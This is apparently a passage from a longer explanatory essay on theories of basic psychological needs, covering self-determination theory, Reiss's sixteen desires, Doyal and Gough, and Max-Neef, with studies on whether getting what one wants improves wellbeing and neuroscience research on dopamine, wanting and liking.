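| **Explanatory** | It helps to explain why some surroundings are good for people and others bad |

Thirst fails here too, though for a different reason from Reiss's. It is a bodily need, and the theorists leave it to biology.

Baumeister and Leary describe a need as a drive that people act on, while in self-determination theory, motivating behaviour is one of the secondary criteria for a need. Self-determination theory can therefore more easily accommodate a careerist who might benefit from closeness without feeling much desire for it.

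A need must be essential, so something can be good for people without being a need. Martela and Ryan had found that people who feel they have a positive effect on others report higher wellbeing, which made beneficence a promising fourth need. In 2020 they studied the feeling of having a *negative* effect on others. It was associated with various signs of ill-being, but it predicted nothing further once they accounted for the frustration of the three existing needs. They concluded that beneficence may enhance wellbeing without being a need.

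This procedure favors needs already on the list, because a new candidate has to predict something that autonomy, competence and relatedness don't. If beneficence had been on the list first, relatedness would have had to pass the same test against it, and it might not have passed.

### Ten candidates compared

One way round this problem is to test all the candidates together. In 2001 Kennon Sheldon, Andrew Elliot, Youngmee Kim and Tim Kasser compared ten: autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, security, pleasure and stimulation, self-actualisation or meaning, physical thriving, popularity or influence, and money or luxury. Participants described the most satisfying event in some period of their lives, then rated how strongly they had experienced each of the ten during it. The researchers also examined which of the ten were associated with good feelings about the event.

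Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four on both measures. The other was self-esteem. Meaning, physical thriving, popularity and money mattered less. The pattern was similar over three different time frames and in both American and South Korean samples. A final study asked about *unsatisfying* events, with broadly similar results. (Vansteenkiste and colleagues, summing up the satisfying and unsatisfying events together, put the three needs in the top five.)

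On these results alone, self-esteem qualifies as a need about as well as the other three. Self-determination theorists leave it out because they think it isn't distinct from them. In their view, people worry about their worth mainly when one of the three needs is frustrated, and think well of themselves when all three are met. This may be right, but it is a theoretical argument about causes, which the ranking doesn't establish.

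A study of satisfying events also can't show that anything is necessary. Even if people had felt capable and close to others in nearly all their best moments, it would not follow that people who seldom feel capable end up badly off. Most good parties have music, but that doesn't show that people need music. The question about unsatisfying events helps somewhat, but an unsatisfying event is much less serious than pathology.

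Tay and Diener (2011) studied wellbeing more generally, using a survey of 123 countries. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were each separately linked to wellbeing, and most of these links remained after the researchers allowed for income and for other needs such as food, shelter, safety and respect. This is better evidence of universality than data from two countries, but it is still correlational.

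### Power and security as substitutes

Power and security have often appeared on lists of human motives. Self-determination theorists accept that people want both, but think these desires largely compensate for unmet needs. In their account, people come to crave security when those around them are controlling or uncaring, or ask too much of them. Someone who wants power may be trying to make up for a lack of autonomy.

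Suppose a manager dictates every detail of a clerk's day, and the clerk begins to dream of having subordinates. If the theory is right, he would lose interest in commanding others once he had some say over his own work, and putting him in charge of others while his boss still dictated his work would not help much. Researchers could test both predictions.

A desire that appears when people are deprived can still reflect a need. Sheldon and Gunz found in *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* that people who lack relatedness come to want it, which self-determination theorists take as evidence that relatedness is a need. The difference is whether the person lacks the thing they want or something else. Hungry people want food, which relieves their hunger, but the clerk, on this account, wants power because he lacks something other than power.

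But Baumeister and Leary suggest that the desire for power may well come from the need to belong. Each theory tentatively traces the desire to a need on its own list. Both could be right about different people, but the disagreement suggests that neither has established where the desire comes from.

The argument is weaker for security. A person in a war zone wants safety because she might be killed, and she would still want it however willing, capable and loved she felt. Self-determination theorists can reply that physical safety is a bodily need and that they mean a more general longing for safety and certainty. But then they leave physical safety off their list for the same reason they leave off water, and it is as necessary as water.

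### Five of Reiss's desires

Applied to five of Reiss's sixteen desires, the criteria give mixed results.

| Desire | Are people worse off without it? | Is it distinct from other needs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Social contact** | Yes, if it includes lasting relationships | Yes | Passes in part |
| **Curiosity** | Perhaps, judging by studies of novelty | Unclear | Lacks evidence |
| **Power** | Little sign of it | Probably not | Fails, tentatively |
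| **Vengeance** | Not unless someone has wronged them | Probably not | Fails |
| **Independence** | Not shown | Depends on its meaning | Lacks evidence |

Reiss's *social contact* is a desire for other people's company, and someone could satisfy it with a different crowd every night. *The need to belong* cites evidence that loneliness has little to do with how much social contact a person has. Baumeister and Leary would therefore say that Reiss's entry covers only half of what people need. The other half is a lasting bond, which Reiss partly covers in his entry for family.

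*Curiosity* was not tested directly in any of the studies described so far, but some researchers have proposed novelty as a need. Bagheri and Milyavskaya (2020) found that novelty and variety contributed to wellbeing beyond the usual three needs, and that thwarting them did harm in experiments based on imagined situations. These effects did not depend on how much people liked novelty. González-Cutre and colleagues (2020), using a narrower definition, found some evidence that the benefit did vary with people's openness to experience. Vansteenkiste and colleagues point out that new experiences may excite people without doing them lasting good. Wanting to learn also isn't the same as wanting something new, since a scholar may spend forty years studying one manuscript.

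The evidence so far counts against *power* as a need. Popularity and influence mattered less than the three needs in the comparison of ten candidates, and the desire for power is secondary in both theories. But the evidence is thin, and a good study of people who want influence and never get it could change this conclusion.

*Vengeance* fails more clearly. Both sets of criteria require a need to hold regardless of circumstances, but someone whom nobody has wronged loses nothing by having no one to retaliate against. To support the claim that people who have been wronged need to retaliate, a researcher would have to compare those who did with those who didn't, and find lasting harm in the second group. Even then, those people might have needed safety or an apology rather than retaliation.

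*Independence* can't be sorted until it is clear how it relates to autonomy.

### Does everyone need autonomy?

Reiss objects that some people want very little autonomy and prefer to rely on others. He argues that psychologists therefore should not treat autonomy as something everyone needs.

As it stands, this evidence is about what people want and doesn't bear on the claim. To challenge the claim, Reiss would need to show that some people have little autonomy and still do well. Such people probably exist, but it matters whether they lack what self-determination theorists mean by autonomy.

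A widower who moves in with his daughter and gladly lets her manage his money and plan his meals has given up most of his independence. In self-determination theory, he still has plenty of autonomy, because he is living this way willingly. If his daughter had taken over against his wishes, he would have neither. A teenager whose parents throw him out has independence without autonomy, because he has no choice but to manage alone.

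So the two sides mean different things by the word. Reiss's evidence that people differ in how much they want to decide for themselves is compatible with the claim that everyone needs to act willingly. Contented dependents like the widower are not counterexamples to that claim. A counterexample would be a person who lives under constant pressure, resents it, and flourishes anyway.

That person would be hard to find, partly because of what autonomy means. Someone who wants to take orders and gets a job taking them is acting willingly, and so counts as autonomous. Acting against one's will is also unpleasant in itself, so it is unsurprising that people who lack autonomy are unhappy about it. The interesting claim, which could turn out to be false, is that they also suffer in other ways, such as becoming depressed.

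Autonomy in this sense is also the item on the need list closest to getting what one wants, though the two aren't quite the same. A smoker who gives in to a craving he wishes he didn't have is doing what he wants at that moment without endorsing it. Autonomy has more to do with considered desires than with cravings.

Reiss's objection still applies to anyone who tries to support people's autonomy by making them decide everything for themselves. That supports independence rather than autonomy, and the widower would hate it.

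### Needs without surveys of wellbeing

Psychologists rely on what people report, a well-known weakness because people get used to hardship. A woman who has never been allowed to learn to read may say she is content. Two accounts from outside psychology avoid this problem.

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), the philosopher Len Doyal and the political economist Ian Gough define needs as what people must have to avoid serious harm, by which they mean an impaired ability to pursue one's own goals and take part in the life of one's society. They argue that although people's goals differ, everyone has to be alive and reasonably healthy to pursue them, and able to choose what to do and how to do it. They therefore recognise two basic needs, physical health and autonomy.

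Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" in a third sense, to mean the capacity to make informed choices, which depends on a person's mental health, her understanding of her situation and the opportunities open to her. The contented woman who can't read lacks some of this capacity, even if she lives as she does willingly. The widower has it as long as he could decide to move out.

Doyal and Gough then ask what everyone requires to be healthy and autonomous. Their answer is a longer list of intermediate needs, including nutritious food and clean water, adequate housing, security in childhood, close relationships and education. How people meet these needs varies between cultures, but researchers can check whether the needs are met by looking at malnutrition, disease or literacy instead of asking people how happy they are.

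For Doyal and Gough, relationships matter because people without them become less healthy or less able to act. A careerist who is healthy, knows her own mind and takes a full part in working life would not be seriously harmed by having no friends. Deci and Ryan would say she lacks something essential. The theories disagree because Doyal and Gough set the minimum at being able to act, while Deci and Ryan set it at flourishing.

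The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef distinguished needs from "satisfiers", the things that meet them. *Human Scale Development* (1991) lists nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He believed these needs are the same in every culture and period, and that only the satisfiers change. He classed food and shelter, for instance, as satisfiers of the need for subsistence rather than as needs.

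One satisfier can affect several needs at once. Max-Neef's example of a good one is breastfeeding, which feeds a baby and also contributes to protection, affection and identity. An overprotective family meets the need for protection but gets in the way of other needs, such as freedom. Pseudo-satisfiers give only a false sense of meeting a need. Max-Neef counts status symbols as pseudo-satisfiers of the need for identity.

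This helps explain why people can want something badly, get it, and be no better off. Someone who buys a new phone to feel closer to friends has a real need for affection but has chosen a satisfier that may not meet it. Self-determination theorists give a similar account of the clerk who wants power. Two people with identical needs may also have quite different desires, because they have learned different ways of meeting those needs.

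Max-Neef says less about how to check his list. Like Baumeister and Leary, he held that unmet needs produce pathologies, but he did not apply a test like theirs to each of his nine needs. Idleness, which is on his list, may well be a need, but finding out would require studying people who never get any.

### Whether a need list has to assume a theory of wellbeing

The meaning of "need" depends on what counts as doing well. Critics can therefore say that a list of needs only restates its makers' theory of wellbeing.

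*The need to belong* lists crime among the ill effects of not belonging, along with illness, unhappiness and suicide. But a successful burglar harms other people and may not be doing badly himself. Treating his burglaries as a sign of an unmet need assumes that behaving well is part of living well. Baumeister and Leary also mention reports that young people join violent gangs in order to belong, so the same need could lead a person into crime as well as keep him out of it.

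Self-determination theory is more vulnerable to the objection. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe the three needs as integral to the idea of a fully functioning person. If functioning fully means, in part, acting willingly, being capable and being close to others, then by definition nobody can function fully without them, and no study could show otherwise. The claim would then describe the theorists' ideal rather than what happens to people.

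A natural reply is to measure needs and wellbeing separately and see whether they are correlated. Martela and Sheldon (2019) recommend that national surveys ask about psychological needs alongside subjective wellbeing (roughly, how happy and satisfied people say they are). They think this would help explain how economic and social conditions affect people's lives, and would also measure an aspect of wellness that happiness questions miss. These two purposes are hard to combine, because if need satisfaction is part of wellbeing, its correlation with wellbeing is partly guaranteed.

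The questions can overlap too. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* (2024), a systematic review, found 31 original questionnaires, 23 of them based on self-determination theory, and no consensus about what makes a psychological need fundamental. One of its sample statements for competence is "I feel I am very good at the things I do at work." A depressed employee might disagree because she is depressed, even if she is excellent at her job. Ratings by outsiders, like those in the study of pregnant teenagers, help with this problem, and so do experiments in which researchers thwart a need and observe the effects.

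Another reply is to use harms that every plausible theory of wellbeing would recognise. Hedonists count severe depression as bad because it is painful, desire theorists because people want to be rid of it and it stops them doing what they care about, and most objective-list theorists because it keeps people from the goods on their lists. A researcher who shows that isolation causes depression doesn't have to decide which theory is right. This is the best answer to the objection, but it works only for needs whose absence causes such harm. It is much less useful for saying what people need to flourish, since the theories disagree about what flourishing is.

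Doyal and Gough accept that they are assuming something, and try to assume as little as possible. They assume that it is bad for people to be unable to pursue their goals or take part in society. A desire theorist could agree about pursuing goals. The claim about taking part in society is more debatable, since a recluse might not mind being unable to. Doyal and Gough can answer that he should at least be able to choose.

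The critics are right that a list of needs requires some standard of doing well, but that doesn't make every list equally good. Several standards, including health, happiness and the ability to act, support counting close relationships as a need, and none of them supports counting vengeance as one. The case for autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense is less secure, because much of the evidence consists of people's own reports of how willingly they act and how well they feel.

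## Whether people who get what they desire are better off

Suppose someone befriends the careerist, who has never cared about other people's company. If self-determination theory is right, the friendship will do her about as much good as it would someone who had longed for a friend, but if people benefit only from getting what they want, it will do her no good. Psychologists can test these predictions by asking many people how far a need is met, how much they want it met, and how well they are doing.

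### Whether a need has to be wanted

The test depends on one number in a statistical model. Take competence as the example. The researcher scores felt competence and desire for competence so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, which puts a person ahead of roughly five people in six. The researcher then finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit this equation:

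wellbeing = *a* + *b* × competence + *c* × desire + *d* × competence × desire

The last part is the interaction term. For each person, a one-unit increase in felt competence is associated with an increase in wellbeing of *b* + *d* × desire. If *d* is zero, that increase is *b* for everyone, however much they want to be competent. If *d* is positive, the increase is larger for people who want competence more.

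In one study of employees, described below, *b* was 0.50 and *d* was 0.22. An employee whose motive to achieve was one standard deviation above average gained 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72 from feeling competent, while one whose motive was one standard deviation below average gained 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28. The less motivated employee would have gained nothing only if *d* had been as large as *b*.

*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) reports two versions of this test. In the first study, 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian first-year psychology students rated how far their needs for autonomy, relatedness and competence were met, and how important it was to them to have each need met. The measure of wellbeing combined high self-esteem with few symptoms of depression. Feeling autonomous and feeling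 competent were each associated with higher wellbeing (0.36 and 0.41). The interaction terms, which test whether that association was stronger for people who rated the need as more important, were 0.01 for autonomy, 0.05 for relatedness and −0.02 for competence. None was distinguishable from zero.

This is weaker support for self-determination theory than it looks, because hardly anyone in the study resembled the careerist. Average ratings of importance ran from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, so many of the "low" scorers probably still thought the needs fairly important. Relatedness also had almost no link with wellbeing (0.04) once Chen and colleagues had allowed for the other two needs, so it isn't very informative that its benefit was the same for everyone.

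The second study was better on both counts. It involved 1,051 students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. The researchers used half of them to develop a new questionnaire and the other half (526) to test their predictions. This time they asked how much the students would like certain changes in their lives, such as feeling more liked and accepted by people they cared about. Average desire ranged from 2.4 out of 5 in Peru to 3.8 in China. Satisfaction of each need was linked to vitality, or a sense of energy (0.19 for autonomy, 0.22 for relatedness and 0.42 for competence), and frustration of each was linked to symptoms of depression. These links remained after Chen and colleagues allowed for the students' satisfaction with their health and finances. The six interaction terms, three for satisfaction and three for frustration, all lay between −0.08 and 0.07, and again none was significant.

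The new question also had a problem. A student who has plenty of close friends and a student who doesn't care about having friends may both want no change in that part of their lives. Both then get a low score for desire, even though the first student does care about having friends.

A non-significant result also doesn't show that the true interaction is zero. The probabilities that Chen and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 0.1 either way for most of their interaction terms. Suppose the true interaction for competence were 0.1 and the average gain were 0.4. Someone with a fairly strong desire for competence would gain 0.5, and someone with a fairly weak desire would gain 0.3. So desire could make a modest difference that these studies didn't detect, but their results are hard to reconcile with the view that only people who want a need met benefit from meeting it.

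Chen and colleagues also cite research on adults who are more like the careerist, in that they avoid attachment, crave independence and regard close relationships as unimportant. Carvallo and Gabriel (2006) found that these people benefited from relatedness too.

### Motives that people don't report

The contrary findings come from psychologists in Murray's tradition, who infer motives from the stories people tell about pictures. They call these motives implicit and think people acquire them in early childhood by learning which experiences are rewarding. Hofer and Busch (2011), in *Satisfying one's needs for competence and relatedness*, studied 259 people in Germany and Cameroon. The strength of people's achievement motive predicted how much their job satisfaction depended on feeling competent. The strength of their affiliation motive, the wish for warm and friendly company, predicted how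 much their satisfaction with a relationship depended on feeling close to others.

Schüler, Brandstätter and Sheldon (2012), in *Do implicit motives and basic psychological needs interact to predict well-being*, suspected that the two traditions got different answers because they asked about different outcomes. Researchers who found that motives mattered had asked about one part of life, such as work or sport, while those who found no difference had asked about life in general.

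They first surveyed 165 employees, measuring their achievement motives and how competent they felt, and a few weeks later asked them about a typical working day. They then surveyed 202 students, asking how they had felt over the last few weeks and how they felt in a particular situation while studying. One of the outcomes was flow, which means being absorbed in what one is doing.

The table shows how much people gain from having a need met when their motive for it is one standard deviation above or below average. It includes a later study of autonomy. The studies used different scales, so the figures are best compared within each row.

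| Need met and outcome | Strong motive | Weak motive |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and flow at work (employees) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Competence and positive feelings at work (employees) | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Competence and flow while studying (students) | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Competence and positive feelings while studying (students) | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Autonomy and flow while learning (students) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

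When the same 202 students described the last few weeks in general, feeling competent was still associated with more flow and better moods, but the strength of their achievement motive made no significant difference. Schüler and colleagues conclude that both traditions are right. A person who cares little for achievement gets less out of a successful afternoon's study than a keen student does, but her overall well-being also depends on the rest of her life.

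This is a sensible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Among the students, the interaction terms for studying were only just significant and accounted for about 2% of the variation in how they felt. Motives could easily have had a similarly small effect on general wellbeing that a sample of 202 people was too small to detect. Feeling competent also unexpectedly reduced bad moods *more* among students with a weak achievement motive. That effect disappeared when the researchers rescored the motive to separate hope of success from fear of failure, but they did this only after seeing the result.

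The finding about autonomy in the last row of the table is the most serious challenge to Deci and Ryan. In *Do Some People Need Autonomy More Than Others?*, Schüler, Sheldon and colleagues asked 187 students to write stories about pictures, and counted how often the characters set their own goals and took responsibility for what they did. Students whose characters rarely did so got no significant increase in flow from feeling autonomous. A second picture test gave almost identical figures, although scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.27. But the lack of a significant increase is consistent with anything from a slight loss (−0.06) to a gain of 0.21, which would be two thirds of what the other students got.

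In a second study, 127 people who took little exercise imagined joining a sports course. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine either a coach who offered choices or one who made the decisions himself. The first coach made people feel more autonomous, and feeling autonomous went with greater wellbeing, except among people with a weak disposition towards autonomy. Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the coach's style caused the difference in felt autonomy. It is less clear that felt autonomy caused the greater wellbeing, and the participants only imagined the coach.

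Other studies have had similar results. In *Implicit Motives and Basic Need Satisfaction in Extreme Endurance Sports*, Schüler, Wegner and Knechtle studied 93 extreme endurance athletes and found that those with a strong achievement motive got more flow from feeling competent than the others did. The wider literature is mixed. Neubauer and Lerche (2020) suggest that whether such differences appear may depend on which outcome and which personal characteristic the researcher measures.

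These findings do not support giving people what they say they want, because the motives were inferred from stories. When researchers in this tradition asked people directly about their motives, the answers did not predict who would benefit more from feeling competent or close to others. Both sides therefore agree that, at least for these needs, what people say they want is a poor guide to who will gain from getting it.

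The findings are also less surprising than they seem, because the researchers define an implicit motive as a capacity to find a certain kind of experience rewarding. If the picture test works, people who score highly for achievement should find achievement more rewarding. The score is useful, but it is closer to a measure of what a person enjoys than of what she wants.

### Feeling capable and feeling well

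Questions about needs and wellbeing overlap in these studies too. Chen and colleagues measured frustrated competence with statements such as "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make", and the outcome was symptoms of depression. They counted self-esteem as part of wellbeing in their first study, whereas it was a possible need in the 2001 comparison of ten candidate needs. In the studies of students, the flow questionnaire covered whether they felt that everything was under control, which is close to asking whether they felt competent.

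This overlap biases results in favour of self-determination theory. If two questionnaires partly measure the same thing, people who score highly on one will tend to score highly on the other, whatever they want. Researchers will then find that satisfying these needs benefits everybody, including people who don't value them, but part of the apparent benefit will come from the overlap between the questionnaires.

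Cause and effect are also uncertain, because being cheerful may make people feel more capable and better loved. Chen and colleagues collected all their data at one time and say they can't draw causal conclusions. Other studies offer somewhat better evidence. Reis and colleagues (2000) found that people felt better on days when their needs were better met, even after allowing for lasting differences between people, so cheerful personalities can't be the whole explanation. Sheldon and Filak (2008) brought about need satisfaction in an experiment and found that it affected wellbeing. Boone and colleagues (2014) found that frustrated needs went with an increase in bulimic symptoms over six months. These studies make it more likely that meeting needs does people good, but they don't compare people who want a need met with people who don't.

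### Whether people come to want what they lack

People might not need to know what benefits them if going without it made them want it, as hunger makes them want food. The most direct evidence for this is Sheldon and Gunz's finding that people come to want whichever of the three needs they lack. They used a survey, an experiment and a study that followed people over time, so their conclusion doesn't rest on correlation alone.

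Sheldon and Gunz found that people whose needs were more than met did not want less. Hunger is different, since a large meal usually ends it. The result is awkward for Reiss and for Baumeister and Leary, who all expect desire to weaken once people have enough. They could reply that few people feel *too* competent or *too* well loved, so the surplus in the study was not a real excess. In any case, the fact that someone still wants a thing is weak evidence that she lacks it.

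Desire can also point to the wrong lack. The second study by Chen and colleagues includes correlations between how frustrated the students felt and what they wanted to change:

| | Wanted more autonomy | Wanted more relatedness | Wanted more competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy frustrated** | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| **Relatedness frustrated** | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| **Competence frustrated** | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

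Across each row, the frustration goes most closely with a desire for what is missing, as Sheldon and Gunz would predict. Down the columns, a desire does not always go most closely with the matching frustration. The wish for more competence had a stronger link with feeling pressured (0.39) than with feeling incompetent (0.32), and the wish for more closeness was about as strongly linked to feeling pressured (0.30) as to feeling excluded (0.27). Students who wanted one change also tended to want the others. A friend who heard a student say that she wanted to be closer to people could reasonably guess that something was wrong, but the student might be feeling pressured rather than excluded, so asking about her workload might help more than inviting her to a party.

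People who lack something for a long time may not desire it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who want a need met and keep failing may eventually decide that it doesn't matter. This fits a difference between their two studies. In the first, students who felt close to others rated closeness as more important, but in the second, such students wanted less change in their relationships. People may learn to value friendship by having friends, so those who have gone longest without them may be the least likely to say they need any. Asking the careerist what she wants wouldn't show whether this has happened to her or she simply doesn't care for company.

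### Reaching the goals one set

People also have larger, longer-term goals. In *The Path Taken*, Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009) surveyed 147 recent graduates of two American universities twice, a year apart. They asked how much the graduates valued various goals, how far they had attained them, and how they were doing. Self-determination theorists call goals such as personal growth, close relationships and helping others intrinsic, and wealth, fame and an attractive image extrinsic.

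Graduates tended to make progress towards the goals they valued, of either kind. Progress towards the intrinsic goals was associated with better psychological health, but progress towards wealth, fame and image was associated with more signs of ill-being and not with better psychological health. Niemiec and colleagues also found that changes in need satisfaction accounted statistically for the link between intrinsic goals and psychological health, as their theory predicts.

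This is the most direct evidence in this section, because the graduates wanted something and said they were getting it. But very few people are rich or famous two years after university, so the graduates were rating their progress, and someone who works long hours to get rich may be worse off at 24 but better off at 45. Those who made more progress may also have had more stressful jobs, which would explain some of the ill-being even if the money itself did no harm.

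*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream* (Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of about 70,000 people. Those who put extrinsic goals ahead of intrinsic ones tended to report lower wellbeing and more ill-being, with correlations of around 0.2 in size. This is a far larger body of evidence, but most of it is about what people aim for, not whether they get it. People who crave wealth may be less happy than others because of the craving itself, because they neglect other things, or because earlier unhappiness made wealth look attractive. None of these explanations would show that a person who wants money is no better off for getting it.

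The graduates also wanted close relationships and did well when they got them, so the findings do not show that satisfying desires is generally useless either. Their well-being seems to have depended more on what they wanted than on whether they got it.

### Predicting what will please us

A person may pursue the wrong thing because she expects to enjoy it more than she will. Gilbert and Wilson (2000) call this "miswanting", in a chapter of that name. In the best-known example, from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), university lecturers predicted how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure (a permanent post). They expected the outcome to make a large difference for several years, but the happiness reported by former colleagues differed much less between those who had got tenure and those who hadn't. *Immune Neglect* attributes the overestimate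 partly to people's failure to foresee how well they would come to terms with disappointment.

The predictions came from one group of lecturers and the reports from another, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine and colleagues, 2012) criticizes this kind of research more generally, because researchers often ask people to predict how they will feel about an event but later ask how they feel *in general*, when the event may not be on their minds. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted their feelings fairly well when the questions were clearer. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people still overestimate in studies that avoid the ambiguity. The size of the error is still disputed.

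Even a large error of this sort would make desire only somewhat less reliable as a guide. Someone who expects tenure to make her very happy, but finds that it makes her only slightly happy, was still right to prefer it to being turned down. She would be wrong to give up something better for it, such as much of her time with her children for six years. The error also concerns only feelings. A lecturer who wanted tenure so that she could finish a long book may have had good reason to want it, even if it did little for her mood.

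### Testing Reiss's sixteen desires

Reiss claims that people find their lives more meaningful when they satisfy the desires that matter most to them. In terms of the equation above, he predicts a positive interaction, so status should benefit someone who craves it more than someone who doesn't. Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of effect and didn't find one, but they tested only autonomy, competence and relatedness, and nearly everyone wants some of those. None of the studies described here used Reiss's list. His theory might fit better for desires like status, order or vengeance, which some people hardly feel at all.

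A fair test would also need a different equation, because Reiss thinks that people can have too much of a thing as well as too little. The researcher would have to ask people how much company they prefer and how much they have, then see whether those with a smaller gap find their lives more meaningful, especially when company ranks high among their desires. Ideally, the researcher would measure the gap first and the sense of meaning some months later, and would also ask a friend or relative.

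## Wanting and liking in the brain

A lecturer who wants tenure because she overestimates how happy it will make her might want it less if someone corrected her mistake. But people can also pursue something that doesn't please them without misjudging how much they will enjoy it. The brain has one system that draws an animal towards a reward and another that produces the pleasure of getting it, and one can be active without the other. Neuroscientists call the pull *wanting*, or incentive salience, and the pleasure *liking*.

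Much of the evidence comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan. In the 1980s they believed, like most of their field, that pleasure came from dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. The neuroscientist Roy Wise had argued for this view because animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming.

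### Pleasure without pursuit, and the reverse

An animal that stops working for food may no longer enjoy it, or may enjoy it as much as before but no longer be motivated to get it. To find out which, Berridge needed a sign of enjoyment that didn't require effort from the animal, so he used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. A researcher can therefore put a few drops of sugar solution into a rat's mouth and count its reactions.

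In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe rats injected with a toxin that removed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two brain regions involved in reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they showed the normal signs of pleasure when sugar solution reached their mouths. These signs were more than a fixed reflex, because the rats could learn to dislike a sweet taste and then gaped at it instead.

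Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) tried the opposite in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards*, which studied mice with too much dopamine. A mutation left these mice with a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine away, and they had about 70% more dopamine between their brain cells than ordinary mice. Both groups learned to run down a short corridor to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants paused about once a trial, compared with about 15 times for ordinary mice, and turned back a fifth as often. Both groups moved at the same speed while running, so the extra dopamine hadn't simply made the mutants faster.

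The researchers then let the mice drink sugar water at three strengths and examined slow-motion video of their faces. The mutants showed no more pleasure than the ordinary mice.

The ordinary mice caught up after more practice, so the mutants may have been ahead partly because they learned faster. Another experiment suggests that learning and wanting are separate too. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice that could not make dopamine. After a dose of caffeine, they learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze, but they showed this only on a later day, when a drug had restored their dopamine.

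According to *Putting desire on a budget*, the neuroscientist John Salamone found that changing an animal's dopamine changes how hard it will work for the food it prefers, but not which food it prefers when neither takes any work to get. On this rival account of what dopamine does, the extra dopamine may have made the run seem like less effort without making the cereal more attractive. On either account, the effort an animal makes is a poor measure of how much it enjoys what it gets.

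### How a cue gets its pull

In Berridge and Robinson's account, wanting usually begins with a cue, such as a sight, sound or smell that an animal has learned comes before a reward. The cue triggers a burst of dopamine, which makes the cue attractive and drives the animal to seek the reward. Dopamine cells often respond more strongly to the cue than to the reward.

The pleasure of getting the reward depends on other, much smaller sites called hedonic hotspots. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists sites in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. It adds another in the olfactory tubercle, where stimulating opioid receptors increased rats' pleasure reactions to sugar. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson describe the systems for wanting as large and robust and those for liking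 as smaller and fragile. If they are right, strong wanting should be easier to produce than strong pleasure.

The same cue can trigger a strong desire at one time and none at another, depending on circumstances and the state of the body. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they know they can't have one, but begin to as the plane nears its destination.

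Experiments with salt show how quickly wanting can change. Researchers first teach rats that a cue comes before an unpleasantly salty taste, then deplete the rats' bodies of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that the cue then switches from repellent to attractive. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that the response to salt changes even in animals that have never been short of it before, and so could not have learned that it would now taste good. In 2013, Berridge and Mike Robinson (not the Terry Robinson of the addiction research) reported such an experiment, in which rats were suddenly drawn to a cue for salt that they had known only as disgusting.

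These rats could not have been trying to repeat a pleasure they remembered, because salt had never given them any. But rats that lack sodium also like salt more when they taste it, so the experiment isn't an example of wanting without liking. Wanting was a good guide here, because the rats wanted exactly what their bodies needed. It was a much vaguer guide for the students who wanted more closeness when they felt pressured.

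It is less certain that dopamine explains the change. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports no effect on salt appetite from blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. The brain may have more than one way of making an animal want something.

In other experiments, researchers have made rats want something harmful. They stimulated part of a rat's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever the rat encountered a metal rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. According to Robinson and Berridge, the shocks remained unpleasant throughout.

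When researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. An economist who inferred the rats' preferences from these choices would mistake the effect of the pairing for a difference in what the rats value, concluding that some value sugar more and others cocaine.

### Drugs that change what people want

Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction to addiction in 1993. They proposed that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it, and that this change can last for years. Because dopamine drives wanting, the person comes to want the drug more without enjoying it more. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, when they no longer have any discomfort to relieve. The theory is meant for a vulnerable minority, as only 25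 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

Until about 2000, the evidence for a distinction between wanting and liking came almost entirely from animals. Berridge describes the human studies that followed in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). When researchers reduced people's dopamine with drugs or a special diet, people wanted less cocaine, heroin or food, but rated it just as pleasant when they had it. Raising dopamine with the medication L-DOPA did not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure.

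Parkinson's disease depletes the brain's dopamine, and doctors treat it with drugs that make up for the loss, so researchers can study the effects of both reduced and increased dopamine activity. Unmedicated patients can be apathetic about food and other rewards, yet still rate the taste of a milkshake as highly as other people do. Some of the drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take these may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. The urges typically weaken when doctors reduce the dose, so the drugs probably cause them. Causation is hard to establish in people who take drugs by choice.

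A ten-year study of drinkers also fits the theory. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

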